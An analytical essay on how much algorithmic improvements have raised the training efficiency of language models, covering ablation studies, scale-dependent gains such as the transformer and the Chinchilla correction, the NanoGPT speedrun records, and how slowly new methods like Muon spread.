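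Both teams used the same training settings for every change, which puts designs that need different settings at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues also found that the ranking of the successful changes at 1.2 billion parameters did not predict their ranking at 3 billion. Despite these limits, the results are a reason for caution about any tally of claimed gains, and developers' own reports seldom include the comparisons needed to check their claims. Türkoğlu used language models to code 40 technical reports on open models and counted 73 claims of a new architecture or training method. Only 19 included a comparison that changed nothing else, and 34 included no comparison at all.

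Some changes still help at larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests Canon layers, small additions that pass information between neighbouring words, in a model of 8 billion parameters. With them, the model matched the final score of a standard Llama design on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after training on about 30% fewer words. That is a gain of about 1.4x, similar to the better refinements in Gundlach and colleagues' table, and it was measured at roughly 5,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs.

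### How unequal the steps were

Even at small scale, progress looks concentrated in one change. Dividing the measured 7.9x gain by the 1.33x from the four later refinements leaves 5.9x for the switch from the LSTM to the retro transformer.

| Change | Gain | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to retro transformer | 5.9x | 41% |
| Better datasets | 3x | 25% |
| Mixture of experts | 2x | 16% |
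| Tokenizers | 1.6x | 11% |
| Four later refinements together | 1.33x | 7% |
| All | 76x | 100% |

One change accounts for two fifths of the total, and for a much larger share at the compute levels of leading models. But no single change since the transformer comes near 10x in any of these tallies. The gains published from 2018 onwards appear to be 2x or less, and many are close to zero.

How unequal the steps look also depends on how changes are grouped. The 3x for datasets covers years of web scraping, deduplication and filtering, and counting it as one invention would wrongly make progress look more uneven. The transformer combined attention, which translation models already used, with several other design choices. The ablations treat it as one change because the field adopted it as one, but splitting it into parts would make progress look smoother.

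The tally covers only changes that developers adopted. If it also included all the proposals that failed a re-test, the contributions would be far more unequal, because a handful of successes would supply nearly all of the gain. Adopted changes are the relevant set for forecasting how quickly adopted improvements add up, but an estimate of how much a laboratory can expect from its next idea should include the failures.

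### What the compute measure leaves out

Ablations of this kind count arithmetic operations, so they miss many improvements that save something else. FlashAttention speeds up training on chips without changing the number of operations, so its gain in FLOP is exactly 1x. The same is true of methods that divide a model's training among thousands of chips.

Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so their experiments could not show any benefit from handling long documents. Patel and Han used 2,048 tokens, which is still short. Their results also don't capture the benefit of grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when people use it.

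All of these experiments also cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out the later instruction and reasoning stages, where Patel and Han think much of the progress of the past two years took place. Byrnes doesn't count the methods used in those stages as efficiency improvements at all. A reader objected that these methods do save compute in a sense, because a small model trained with them can match a much larger one trained without them.

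Stability may be the most serious omission from estimates of compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD in batches of more than 128 passages, and they note that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules make training more reliable but save few operations. Patel and Han suggest that better recipes contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. If an older recipe breaks down at a certain size, no amount of extra compute will make it match the newer one, so the newer one's compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

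## Inventions whose advantage grows with computing power

On a log scale, gains measured in small experiments account for only 43% of the 22,000x improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the rest comes from inventions that help more at larger scale. If they are right, one invention can keep raising the measured gain for years after it is published, as long as developers keep using more compute. The trend would then look smooth even if nobody invented anything new.

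### How one invention can raise the trend for years

A language model's loss never reaches zero, because no model can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues put the floor at 1.9, a perplexity of about 7. The part of the loss above the floor is called the reducible loss, and it usually falls as a power of the training compute C:

old method: A × C^(−a)

new method: B × C^(−b)

A and B set the level of each curve, while a and b set how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Suppose the old method uses C operations and the new method reaches the same loss with D operations. Then

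B × D^(−b) = A × C^(−a)

D = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

gain = C/D = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out of the formula and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is greater than a, the gain keeps growing with compute. The logarithm of the gain is a constant plus (1 − a/b) times the logarithm of C, so when compute grows by the same factor every year, the log gain rises smoothly, by the same amount each year.

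The gain can also be written in terms of the new method's compute, D, as (A/B)^(1/a) × D^(b/a − 1). This is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match a model trained with the new one. For a scale-dependent invention, the two formulas give different answers at the same compute budget.

### LSTMs and transformers at many sizes

To measure the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same web text. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes, then fitted a formula that predicts the best learning rate for any size. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than single-layer ones at every scale.

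The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the LSTM's reducible loss by 14% and the modern transformer's by 19%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with the LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with the modern transformer.

The measured gap widened accordingly, from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a lower loss. The retro and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later refinements mostly give a similar gain at every scale. Replacing the AdamW optimiser with the older SGD also made little difference to the exponent.

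Putting the fitted curves into the formula shows how the gain would grow beyond the experiments. These figures use rounded constants and are approximate.

| Modern transformer's compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15x |
| 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 90x |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²² | 540x |
| 10²² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200x |

The two designs are the same in every row, but the gain grows sixfold with each hundredfold increase in compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the measured gain grows about 1.9x a year without any further invention.

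Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget. They estimate a gain of about 352x from the switch from the LSTM to an early transformer, 3.7x from a correction to how developers divided their compute, and 2.6x from everything else, which multiply to a total of 3,360x. On a log scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the total gain, and the switch and the correction together account for 88%. The first version of their paper put the total at 6,930x.

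The total also depends on which of the two formulas one uses. With the retro transformer's curve, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times the compute to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but a transformer could match an LSTM trained with that much compute using about 1/230 as much. The product of the published figures (352 × 3.7 ≈ 1,300) is close to the larger number. The two numbers differ by a factor of about six, close to the 6.5x that Gundlach and colleagues leave unexplained.

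### The Chinchilla correction

The 3.7x gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and training text, without changing the network's architecture. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

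Gundlach and colleagues did not test this correction by training models. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for the loss is right and calculated how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes. The rules give very different models for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla rule | 6 billion | 370 billion | 0.43 |

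A model built by the Chinchilla rule could reach a reducible loss of 0.53 with 3.7 times less compute.

This gain also depends on scale. By the same formula, the two rules are almost equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP, while at 10²⁴ FLOP the correction gives a gain of about 18x. The largest training runs of 2022 and 2023 used at least that much compute, so the correction may count as a breakthrough. But the larger figures hold only if developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly, far beyond the range where he tested it.

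### Progress measured from different starting points

When an invention's advantage grows with compute, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the method of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that all use mixture of experts and are identical except that each is trained with more compute than the last.

The models improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. Against a plain transformer, their gain stays at 2x from year to year, so the rate of improvement is 0%. Both comparisons use the same models and training methods.

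Measured progress could therefore stay rapid for decades even if no new method reached current models. The 63% is real in the sense that an LSTM would need ever more compute to keep up. But a developer who already uses transformers benefits only from gains over current methods, so the 63% does not show that they can train next year's model with less compute than this year's.

Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress mostly miss this distinction. Ho and colleagues assumed that a given year's improvements help small and large models equally. Since later models are usually larger, a gain that grows with scale would look like steady improvement over time in their data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly assumes that better methods raise the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute without making it steeper. Testing this assumption would require frontier models from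 the same period with very different compute budgets, and the paper leaves that test for later work.

### Other inventions that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain, but newer work suggests that the gain grows with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a formula in which the advantage over a plain transformer depends on the share of the network that is active, and this share has a stronger effect as compute rises. The researchers fitted the formula to designs with advantages below 6x, and it accurately predicted the advantages of designs above that level.

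*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, collects estimates of this kind, including a gain of about 7x at 10²² FLOP from that formula and one of about 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP from another study. The two disagree considerably, since the larger gain comes at the smaller scale, but both are well above 2x. If mixture of experts does improve with scale, the 0% in the previous example is too low, although the models would still improve more slowly against a plain transformer than against an LSTM.

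Some changes hurt small models. Sparse attention, which lets each word draw on only some of the earlier words, had a gain of 0.52x in a GPT-2-style model with about 50 million parameters, so it needed almost twice as much compute as ordinary attention. In a model with about 110 million parameters, its gain was 0.96x. Multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model is in use, had a gain of 0.67x in the smaller model and 0.93x in the larger one. Rotary position encoding and layer normalisation helped at both sizes.

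These results fit a division between compute-dependent advances, which are mostly changes to attention, and compute-independent ones. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments used only two model sizes, neither attention variant reached 1x, and training stopped at about a twelfth of its normal length. The supposedly compute-independent changes also helped less in the larger model. The gain from rotary encoding fell from 1.87x to 1.35x, and the gain from a package of three such changes fell from 3.5x to 1.8x.

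Gains from better data can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering the training text helps at small compute budgets, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. If so, a tally that multiplies gains measured at different scales can overstate some contributions and understate others.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

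The exponents fit the experiments closely, but the experiments cover a small range of compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho points out that the first version used LSTMs trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to estimate gains at up to 10²³, which he calls "heroically extrapolating". Even the 2023 figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM, and the exponents could change over that range.

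Gundlach and colleagues tested how much a wrong exponent would matter by making the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed the exponent and left the other constants alone, it ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x. The narrower range is fairer because the wider one also changes the losses they measured. But even the narrower range is so broad that the agreement with Ho and colleagues' 22,000x is weak evidence. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain.

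An error of 25% is quite possible. The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001, while the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the modern transformer's is about 0.026. But other teams' exponents for transformers range from 0.092 to 0.154, partly because they used different text and tokenizers. Comparing both designs on the same data avoids much of this problem, but does not help if one design is badly tuned.

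Gundlach and colleagues accept that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's exponent. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They cite the SGD optimiser, which researchers long considered much worse than newer optimisers for transformers, until better settings nearly closed the gap. Their LSTM also has only one layer, which was the better choice in small models, but nobody knows whether it would be at 10²² FLOP.

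Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) have since tested a newer recurrent network, xLSTM, much closer to that scale. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, they trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. They compared xLSTM, a redesigned descendant of the LSTM, with transformers similar to Meta's Llama 2. xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget, so recurrent networks do not have to fall behind as compute grows.

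This does not show that the old LSTM would have kept up. xLSTM alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of feedforward layers that transformers use, and chips can process a whole passage in parallel during training. Developers in 2017 had neither this design nor its training recipe. The comparison also favors xLSTM because Beck and colleagues used passages of 8,192 tokens, and the computation needed for ordinary attention grows with the square of the passage length. One of the researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM, so an independent replication would be useful.

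The result weakens the view that attention is the main reason for the transformer's better exponent, which may come as much from parallel training, feedforward layers or good tuning. It also suggests that without the transformer, developers would have improved recurrent networks, so the alternative to a 2023 transformer would have been better than a scaled-up LSTM from 2012. The 352x figure is therefore probably too high as a measure of the transformer's historical contribution, though it may be right as a comparison of two fixed designs.

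A scale-dependent invention produces a smooth trend only after developers adopt it. At that point, measured efficiency should jump by the gain the invention provides at that scale. Forethought quotes the paper's first version, which extrapolates to a gain of about 91x at the compute used for the original transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated only 7.2x for the transformer, with an interval reaching up to 45.7x, and perplexity records show no large break in 2017.

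Slow adoption could have spread the jump over several years. Alternatively, the LSTMs that laboratories used in 2017 may have been better than the fitted curve suggests, in which case the extrapolated gain is too large. Growing compute alone cannot explain why the record is smooth, because most of the transformer's log gain was already present at 10¹⁸ FLOP, according to the fitted curves.

Scale-dependent methods also fit more recent progress poorly. Ho noted in a February 2026 Epoch AI post that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains that improvement more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

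### Large inventions in small experiments

If gains grow with compute, an important invention may look minor when researchers first test it. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer cross near 10¹³ FLOP, so the LSTM would have performed better in a smaller experiment. A laboratory that compared Kaplan's rule with the Chinchilla rule at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have seen almost no difference. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may reduce performance in small tests but improve it at scales nobody has tried.

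Small tests can also overstate the value of a change. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A lab with little compute therefore risks both rejecting good ideas and adopting bad ones.

Forethought argues that as compute grows, an invention whose advantage increases with scale eventually becomes hard to miss. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers would notice it at once. Attempts to hold back algorithmic research would therefore be less effective while training runs keep growing. The argument holds only if someone tries the idea, which may be less likely if early tests looked poor.

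Large developers also gain more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP may amount to only about 20x over a decade, less than the 32x they attribute to Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. If so, a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than algorithmic progress of 3x a year suggests. But the gains from better data would remain under a cap, and these reached 12x even at small scale in *pretraining progress is mostly data*.

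### What slower growth in compute would do

In the formula, the gain rises faster when compute grows faster. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fivefold, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM would rise by about 1.3x a year instead of 1.9x. If compute stopped growing, the gain would stop rising, and further algorithmic progress would have to come from new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues warn that shortages of energy or chips, or regulation, could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth.

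Forethought illustrates the size of the effect with figures from the paper's first version. With compute growing as it did historically, the gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400x, a doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it was 155x, a doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155x came from the switch to the transformer, so progress at fixed compute was much slower still afterward.

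*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms can raise capability only up to T², where T is the training compute. If T stays fixed, capability stagnates once it reaches that limit, however many algorithms researchers invent.

The same paper offers a more optimistic explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to grow and looked for such methods. With a fixed compute budget, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought likewise thinks that scale-dependence could raise or lower a forecast of progress at fixed compute. Past progress at fixed compute was slow, but the methods available at 10²⁷ FLOP may be very different from those available at 10¹⁸. Compute has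 grown throughout the history of language models, so how well researchers would do without that growth cannot be inferred from past progress.

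## The record history of one small training contest

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, try to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. They have been improving the training for two years while the model has stayed small, so growth in compute cannot explain their progress. The organisers publish the date, description and code of each record, so the contest probably provides the most complete public sequence of single improvements in AI.

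The contest began with AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. In May 2024 his code took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips to reach a loss of 3.28, a perplexity of about 27, on the FineWeb collection of web text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules. Contestants must use the same chips and training text, and repeat their runs enough times to show that the average loss is 3.28 or lower. They can change almost anything else.

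The rules exclude gains from better data. In January 2025, when the record was 2.99 minutes, one contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes with a different tokenizer, but the result did not count. The contest also measures time instead of FLOP, so software that uses the chips more efficiently sets a record even if it saves no operations.

### How large the steps were

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, analysed the contest in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31x speedup. The first record is Karpathy's baseline, so there were 76 improvements, with an average gain of 4.6%. The average hides a sharp change:

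| Period | Improvements | Time (minutes) | Total gain | Average gain per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 45 to 2.93 | 15.3x | 15% |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 56 | 3.01 to 1.43 | 2.1x | 1.3% |

The second period starts from a slightly slower time because the organisers changed the timing rules and re-timed the record with newer software.

The gains were also uneven within the first period. Nobody set a record between early June and early October 2024. Then 11 records in 51 days cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 4.66, accounting for 55% of the contest's total gain on a log scale. The pattern fits Gundlach and colleagues' suspicion that progress comes in bursts, but this burst may only reflect when people became interested in the contest.

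The five largest steps all came in the first six months.

| Record | Main changes | Gain | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 5, October 2024 | Four changes to the network, including a different nonlinear function and normalised attention | 1.47x | 11% |
| No. 2, June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 1.43x | 10% |
| No. 12, November 2024 | Attention over longer stretches of text, using a new software library | 1.43x | 10% |
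| No. 9, November 2024 | Extra connections between layers, two changes to training and output | 1.32x | 8% |
| No. 3, October 2024 | The Muon optimizer | 1.26x | 7% |

Together, these five of the 76 improvements gave a 5x speedup, or 47% of the total log gain before rounding. The ranking covers records up to October 2025. The 36 later records gave only a 1.64x speedup combined, so one of them would need to account for nearly half of that gain to displace Muon.

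A 31x gain therefore accumulated from steps of 1.5x or less. This supports the view that many modest improvements can add up to a large gain, but Karpathy's baseline was already a transformer, so the contest started after the largest known step.

Most of the inequality comes from the difference between early and late records. R, the measure of inequality in the random-arrival model, is about 1.3 for the first 20 improvements, slightly below its value for exponential log gains, and about 2.0 for all 76. Large steps stopped arriving at the early rate, which would not be expected if all 76 improvements were draws from one distribution. Among the 20 improvements after January 2025 that have published times, the largest was 3.8%.

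Records also don't correspond one-to-one with inventions. Record 5 combined four techniques, each worth about 1.1x if the gain is split equally. Muon contributed to several records, including two later ones that refined it and spread its extra work across the chips. The gains from those two and the original Muon record multiply to 1.63x, or 14% of the total log gain. Counted this way, Muon is the largest single contribution, though still far short of 10x.

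The late records improve on each other by so little that measurement becomes a problem. Four records in 2025 probably missed the target loss by about 0.001, and the organisers let them stand because a change they had made themselves was the likely cause. In 2026, the same code took about 82 seconds in the official timing and 86 seconds on a different rented machine (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). That difference is about four times the average improvement from a late record, but contestants avoid most of the problem by comparing the old and new code on one machine.

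### Borrowed and original ideas

METR classified each record by the origin of its main idea.

| Origin | Speedup | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0x | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6x | 14% |

Muon is the only invention among the first 20 records, and its first record accounts for about half of the log gain from inventions. A third of the later records were inventions, but their gains were small. Contestants seem to have used up the known methods first and then had to invent new ones, which was harder.

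METR also graded how obvious each idea was. Shallow changes, such as upgrading a library or tuning a setting, and moderate ones together gave about 21x of the 31x gain, or 88% on a log scale. Record 12 is an example, because the new library behind it was sophisticated but the contestant mostly just switched to it. METR reserves its top grade, "breakthrough", for new research that other developers adopt widely, and Muon received that grade with a gain of 1.26x. Elsewhere in this discussion, "breakthrough" means a tenfold gain.

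Early records mostly came from changes to the network's architecture. Contestants then turned to attention and to dividing work among the chips, and later to the optimizer and to kernels, the low-level programs that run on a chip. So when gains in one part of the system became scarce, contestants found some in another, but these were too small to keep up the early pace.

These grades are one analyst's judgement, made with the help of an AI coding tool. The categories can be blurry, as in the case of Muon. According to Jordan and colleagues, many of Muon's design choices came from an earlier speed contest in image recognition, and a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested its core mathematical method.

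### The contest as a measure of yearly progress

Hans Gundlach, who led the ablation study of the small transformer, treats the contest's baseline as roughly the way OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. He therefore counts the contest's gain as seven years of progress, which works out to about 1.6x a year in FLOP efficiency. METR notes that Parker Whitfill's separate analysis gives a similar rate, although the two estimates of the total gain since 2019 differ almost tenfold. Whitfill estimates a 707x speedup on fixed hardware, including gains from better use of the chips, while Gundlach estimates a reduction in cost of about 75x.

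On this reading, progress was steep at the start because contestants repeated in months what the field had taken years to find. Measured by the contest's own dates instead, progress was about 15x in the first eight months and then slowed to 1.9x a year.

The 1.6x figure is close to the 1.58x a year that Gundlach's experiments imply for 2012 to 2023 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, about the scale of the contest. But the experimental figure includes the switch to the transformer. After that switch, in the years both cover (2019 to 2023), the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85x, while the contest's rate implies 6.77x. Gundlach suggests that some tricks in the contest don't work in larger models, that contestants have over-tuned for this one task, and that his experiments probably missed some inventions.

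He also finds that nearly all the speedup came from using fewer operations, and only about 1.1x from running operations faster. But the speedups from records 7, 10 and 22 to 25, which changed software or arithmetic precision, alone multiply to about 1.2x. Either other records saved operations but made the chips less efficient, or the FLOP estimates, which Gundlach produced with AI tools, are slightly off.

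Gundlach saw no clear sign that any technique in the contest helps more in larger models. If anything, the gains were slightly larger in smaller ones. This fits his view that only a few inventions help more with scale, but a contest with a small, fixed target would be a poor place to find them.

### Power laws in speedrunning

Video-game players have been competing for the fastest run through a game for much longer, and their records show a similar pattern of shrinking steps. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, studied 1,731 records in 25 categories of game. They found that the size of an improvement depends on how many came before it:

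log gain of improvement number t ≈ A × tᵝ

A sets the size of the first improvement and β sets how fast later ones shrink. Over the first 50 records of each game, β averaged about −0.93, so each doubling of the number of records roughly halved the typical improvement. If β is below −1, the log gains add up to a finite total and the record time approaches a floor above zero. Otherwise, the total grows without limit, though very slowly when β is near −1.

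With β = −0.93, the first 20 of 76 improvements would account for about 70% of the total log gain. In the NanoGPT contest they accounted for 79%, so its improvements shrank somewhat faster than in a typical game. Records became more frequent, rising from about 2.5 a month in the first period to four a month in the second, but the log gain per month still fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level.

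The timing also conflicts with the simplest version of the best-idea model. If people tried ideas at a constant rate and only a new best counted, the wait for each record would be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Erdil and Sevilla found that waits in both games and machine learning were roughly constant or grew slowly. Exponential growth in the number of attempts, as in Jones's model of recipes, could explain this, but Erdil and Sevilla object that a model with a freely chosen rate of attempts can fit any history of records.

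They then tried the pattern on machine-learning benchmarks, using 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They measured improvements in the log odds of error, the logarithm of the ratio of errors to correct answers. The power law predicted the size of the next improvement with an average error of 17%, compared with 24% for a forecast that assumed no improvement. β was about −0.57, so improvements shrank more slowly on benchmarks than in game records, which they took as a sign that the benchmarks were far from their limits.

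The benchmark evidence for a power law is weak. No series had more than 13 improvements, and a model in which steps shrink exponentially did almost as well as the power law. The benchmark results also combine the effects of better methods with those of more compute and data.

Their estimate of surprises is more useful for judging how lumpy progress is. Improvements varied so widely around the trend that the top of the 95% range for the next one is about 54 times the bottom. About one improvement in 50 should be ten times as large as recent ones. But size here is measured in log odds, so a step ten times as large is not a tenfold saving in compute. After a run of 1% gains, it would be a gain of only about 10%.

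### What carries over to larger models

The contest has a second track, with a 350-million-parameter model and a lower target loss of 2.92. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the recipe from the small track, and the time fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes in a single record. The recipe gave a 12x gain here and 15x in the small model, so most of the improvement carried over to a model nearly three times the size. Someone who followed only the second track would see one sudden jump, although it came from 19 successive improvements in the small track.

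The benefit was smaller at 1.5 billion parameters. A version from October 2024 matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code. That is a 2.5x saving, while the small track had reached a speedup of at least 3.4x by then. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures cost and the second measures time.

Of the contest's methods, Muon has spread furthest beyond it. METR reports that GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large models from Chinese companies, were trained with it. This adoption shows that a contest run on eight chips can produce a method useful at a much larger scale, but it doesn't show how much compute the method saved. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy says that many recent improvements to nanochat, the low-cost reproduction of GPT-2, came from the contest.

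Other records depend on the small scale or the particular machine. Jordan concedes that some methods are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on its output scores. A low-precision output layer helped to set a record on the small track in January 2025, but three months later a contestant on the larger track saved time by removing it. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a case in which training ran faster with 56 or 72 adjustable scaling numbers than with 64, probably because of how the chips read memory, though nobody fully understands why. The change saved about 1.5 seconds, but we learn little from it about how to train a frontier model.

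The same account suggests that the late records are a poor guide to what laboratories already know. It describes 16 changes, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. Its author, who had studied language models for six months while working in a job unrelated to AI, came up with most of them. The author calls the changes "pretty surface level" and expects large laboratories to be well ahead.

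The baseline run used about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 2023 training budget that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, and its successors use far less. Ideas that would help a longer run can fail in one this short. djdumpling and two classmates at Yale tried optimizers that rely on slowly updated averages, but these needed more than 1,500 steps to warm up and the whole run lasted about 1,450. They also tried training on shorter passages first, but the software had to recompile each time the length changed, which took more time than the shorter passages saved.

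After a couple of dozen such attempts, most of which made things worse, they set a record in May 2026 by cutting 0.6 seconds from the previous best of 81.8 seconds. The change gave each part of the attention mechanism an adjustable correction that starts at zero. They think it worked because it added something new, whereas a replacement for an existing part has to beat a version that contestants have tuned for months. Later contestants, including the AI agents credited with four records by April 2026, therefore have to search harder for smaller gains. Prime Intellect's agents logged about 10,000 runs in their attempt.

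The published history omits nearly all the failed attempts, so it shows how large the successful steps were but not how likely a new idea is to work. The successes are also not independent evidence about progress at large laboratories, since more than half of the log gain came from methods that contestants imported, some from much larger models.

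## The delay between invention and widespread use

The Muon optimizer set its first record in the NanoGPT contest in October 2024. By July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. But developers have taken years to adopt many other methods. An invention makes leading models more efficient only when developers use it, so a 10x efficiency gain from one afternoon's idea may enter the yearly trend gradually over several years.

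### Spreading one jump over several years

In a 1957 study of hybrid corn, the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of corn land that American farmers planted with the new seed. In each region the share followed an S-shaped curve called a logistic, which is slow at first, steep in the middle and flat near the end. In Iowa it rose from 10% to 90% in about four years. The same curve can describe a new training method:

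A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

A(t) is the share of the method's full log gain that has reached the trend by year t, m is the midpoint of adoption, and k sets how steep the curve is. If the full log gain is J, the method adds J × [A(t + 1) − A(t)] to the trend in the year that starts at t. The steepest year is the one centred on the midpoint, when it adds

J × tanh(k/4)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If adoption takes D years to go from 10% to 90%, then k = 2 ln 9 / D, or about 4.4/D.

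Suppose an invention eventually gives a 10x gain, and the logarithm of the gain follows a logistic curve that takes three years to go from 10% to 90% of its final value. The curve's growth rate k is then 1.46 per year, and the steepest year gives a base-10 log gain of tanh(k/4) = 0.35, or 2.2x. The years on either side give 1.7x each, and the years beyond those give 1.2x each. If the three years instead cover 5% to 95%, the steepest year gives 2.9x.

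| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | Most that a 10x gain adds in one year | Most that a 100x gain adds in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3x | 40x |
| 3 | 2.2x | 5.0x |
| 5 | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| 10 | 1.3x | 1.7x |

If all other improvements together gave the 2.7x a year that Ho and colleagues estimated, a 10x gain adopted over three years would raise the pace to about 6x in the year of fastest adoption. A precise yearly record would show that increase, but even the average pace is uncertain, with their interval running from 1.8x to 6.4x.

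The curve describes the average developer better than the leading one. If half the laboratories have a 10x method and half do not, the average log gain is 0.5, or 3.2x, although no laboratory has that gain. The first laboratory to adopt the method gains the full 10x at once. Slow copying therefore smooths the average but not the jump in the best model. The best model improves gradually only if the method takes time to reach its full value.

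### Poor first versions

Richard Korzekwa of AI Impacts, who worked on the group's study of technological jumps, thinks first versions are usually poor. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first non-stop flight across ended in a crash-landing in Ireland. The first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Designers who want to show that something works will give up other capabilities, as when engineers adapted a First World War bomber to fly farther by giving up its ability to carry bombs.

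Improvement after an invention tends to be fast because the first version leaves many easy changes untried. The highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but after the invention of the laser in 1960 it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Korzekwa thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of his four proposed patterns is mostly wrong, and most of his examples come from a list of suspected jumps.

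Muon went through a similar process, although its first version was already useful. The method rebalances each update to the network's parameters so that no one direction dominates. In *Muon* (2024), Jordan, Jin and colleagues claim more than 30% better use of training data for less than 3% extra time. Their comparisons used a model of 124 million parameters. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonshot had to add weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters, and adjust the size of each parameter's update to train a model of 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens.

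Larger models brought a different problem. Rebalancing a square matrix of width n takes about 30n³ operations, so doubling the width multiplies the work by eight but the number of parameters by only four. *Dion* (2025) questioned an estimate that Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation in a training run as large as that of Llama 3 405B, Meta's biggest model of 2024. The estimate assumed that chips never repeat one another's work, but the software of the time could not avoid this repetition.

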